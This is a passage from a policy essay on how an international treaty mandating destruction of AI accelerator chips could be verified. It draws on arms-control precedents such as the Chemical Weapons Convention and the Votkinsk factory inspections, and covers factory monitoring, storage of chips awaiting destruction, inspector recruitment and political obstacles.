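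Its share would probably be close to zero. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact lifespan is disputed. Most of the accelerators running in 2026 would have worn out or been replaced by 2036. A state could then report that it had destroyed its entire declared stock, ten years late, while operating many times as much computing power as when it signed.

An agreement that stopped production would avoid this, but delay would still be harmful. Today's chips would remain the world's entire capacity until they failed, and better training methods would let them produce more capable models. If states took ten years to destroy the chips, the agreement would provide little protection during the years when the chips were most useful.

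The Convention's timetable would therefore be a poor model, because it left more than half the destruction to the last three years. Most accelerators would have to be destroyed in the first months, and the deadlines would have to allow time to recruit inspectors beforehand. The agreement would also need to limit the total capacity each state could keep, because destroying a percentage of the chips in an old declaration would soon do little to limit capacity if new chips were still arriving.

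### Watching the factories

At the 2026 rate of sales, manufacturers would replace the world's stock of 40 million H100-equivalents in a little over a year. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in a single quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. At that pace, Broadcom alone could replace the world's stock in five years.

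Limits on production would therefore have to start no later than the shredding. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes placing inspectors and cameras in chip factories, interviewing employees and auditing inventories. Firms would also document every transfer of chips and major components along the supply chain.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes a precedent from nuclear arms control. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

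Chips would be harder to check at the factory gate than missiles. A lorry with a 20-tonne load could carry 10,000 accelerators weighing 2 kilograms each, and bare processors would take up far less room. Factories also make chips for other purposes, so inspectors would need to know what each production line was making. Gate checks would work best alongside records of how many silicon wafers went in and how many finished chips came out.

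### Storing chips until their turn comes

Inspectors monitored the last Kentucky rockets for 26 years before the army destroyed them. Even if shredding all the accelerators took only two years, some would wait the full two years, and they could run banned training until they were destroyed. A destruction mandate would therefore need storage rules from the start.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already contains some suitable provisions. A state must give at least 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips, and must concentrate them in fewer facilities if inspectors ask. The treaty also tries to keep the chips apart from ordinary computers, which makes it easier to tell what a building is for.

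Switching off a large data centre is easy to verify. Epoch AI finds these sites from satellite images of their cooling equipment, generators and substations, and sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether they are running. Inspectors could disconnect the high-voltage supply and check that nobody had restored it. This works less well for small numbers of chips, because 1,000 H100-equivalents need only about 0.9 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could supply.

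Leaving the accelerators in their racks until the shredder was ready would help. Once removed, they need no power or cooling and can sit in any warehouse. They would also be tempting to steal, because the equipment is worth about $35,000 per accelerator on the estimate above and buyers already exist. Researchers cited by Epoch AI estimated that smugglers took more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips to China in 2024. Stolen chemical shells would have been dangerous, but there was no comparable market for them.

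Baker and colleagues suggest putting servers in tamper-proof enclosures and using devices to monitor their power use and network traffic, but they list the design of suitable enclosures among the unsolved problems. Idle chips need simpler protection than working ones, since inspectors only have to detect whether someone has switched them on or removed them. Ordinary seals, cameras and frequent counts might be enough for a year or two.

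If storage worked well, owners would question the need for destruction, because sealed accelerators could return to civilian work if the danger passed, and governments might pay less to rent them than to replace them. The argument for destruction is again the risk of breakout, since a government can break seals and expel inspectors in a day. Storage would also have to survive changes of government and budget crises, such as the one at the OPCW in 2026. It may therefore be the better choice for a one-year pause, but keeping chips sealed for ten years would give up most of their useful life anyway.

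### Where the arms control analogy fails

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing in an Uppsala University series, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They asked what kind of inspection a future AI treaty would need and found three ways in which the comparison with earlier treaties fails.

The first is civilian use. They point out that sarin has none, whereas the same GPU cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present. This contrast is slightly overstated, since the Convention also covers industrial chemicals such as chlorine. Destroying accelerators would spare inspectors this judgement, but their civilian value would be lost.

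Recruitment is another difficulty. Inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses expertise because it limits most staff to seven years. Both problems would seriously hinder an inspectorate that had to judge what an AI model can do. Watching a shredder and reading serial numbers requires much less expertise, though the inspectorate would still need some chip specialists to catch decoys.

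Their third concern is that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, whereas the Convention's inspection rules have needed little revision since 1997. A method of shredding would not go out of date that quickly, but the definition of an AI accelerator might, because designers could create chips that fell just outside it. An agreement would need a way to update the definition without renegotiating the treaty. The OPCW took 22 years to make its first change to the Convention's lists of chemicals.

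Because states are reluctant to request challenge inspections, Andersson Sundén and colleagues also propose that unusual readings, for example in data on electricity use or chip exports, should trigger inspections automatically. For a destruction agreement, the trigger could be a building that draws as much power as a data centre but has no declared chips. Factories and ordinary data centres would cause false alarms, so the threshold would need careful testing. A government could also still refuse to let inspectors in.

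In their data, states inspected each other directly in 95 per cent of bilateral treaties, while nearly half of multilateral treaties used an international body. Because so much of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, and China is its main rival, an agreement could begin with the two countries inspecting each other. Other countries would have less reason to trust the results, so a permanent organisation could take over as they joined.

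Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open whether governments would agree to such a treaty. Wan, Tefera and colleagues are pessimistic in a companion piece, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. They count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that states accept inspection when they feel highly vulnerable to one another and have enough trust to negotiate.

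Their subject is autonomous weapons, many of which can run on ordinary civilian hardware. The data centres that train leading AI models are much easier to find, so inspecting accelerators looks technically easier than their comparison suggests. The political obstacle is the same, and the two governments would have to overcome it while both were still buying more chips.
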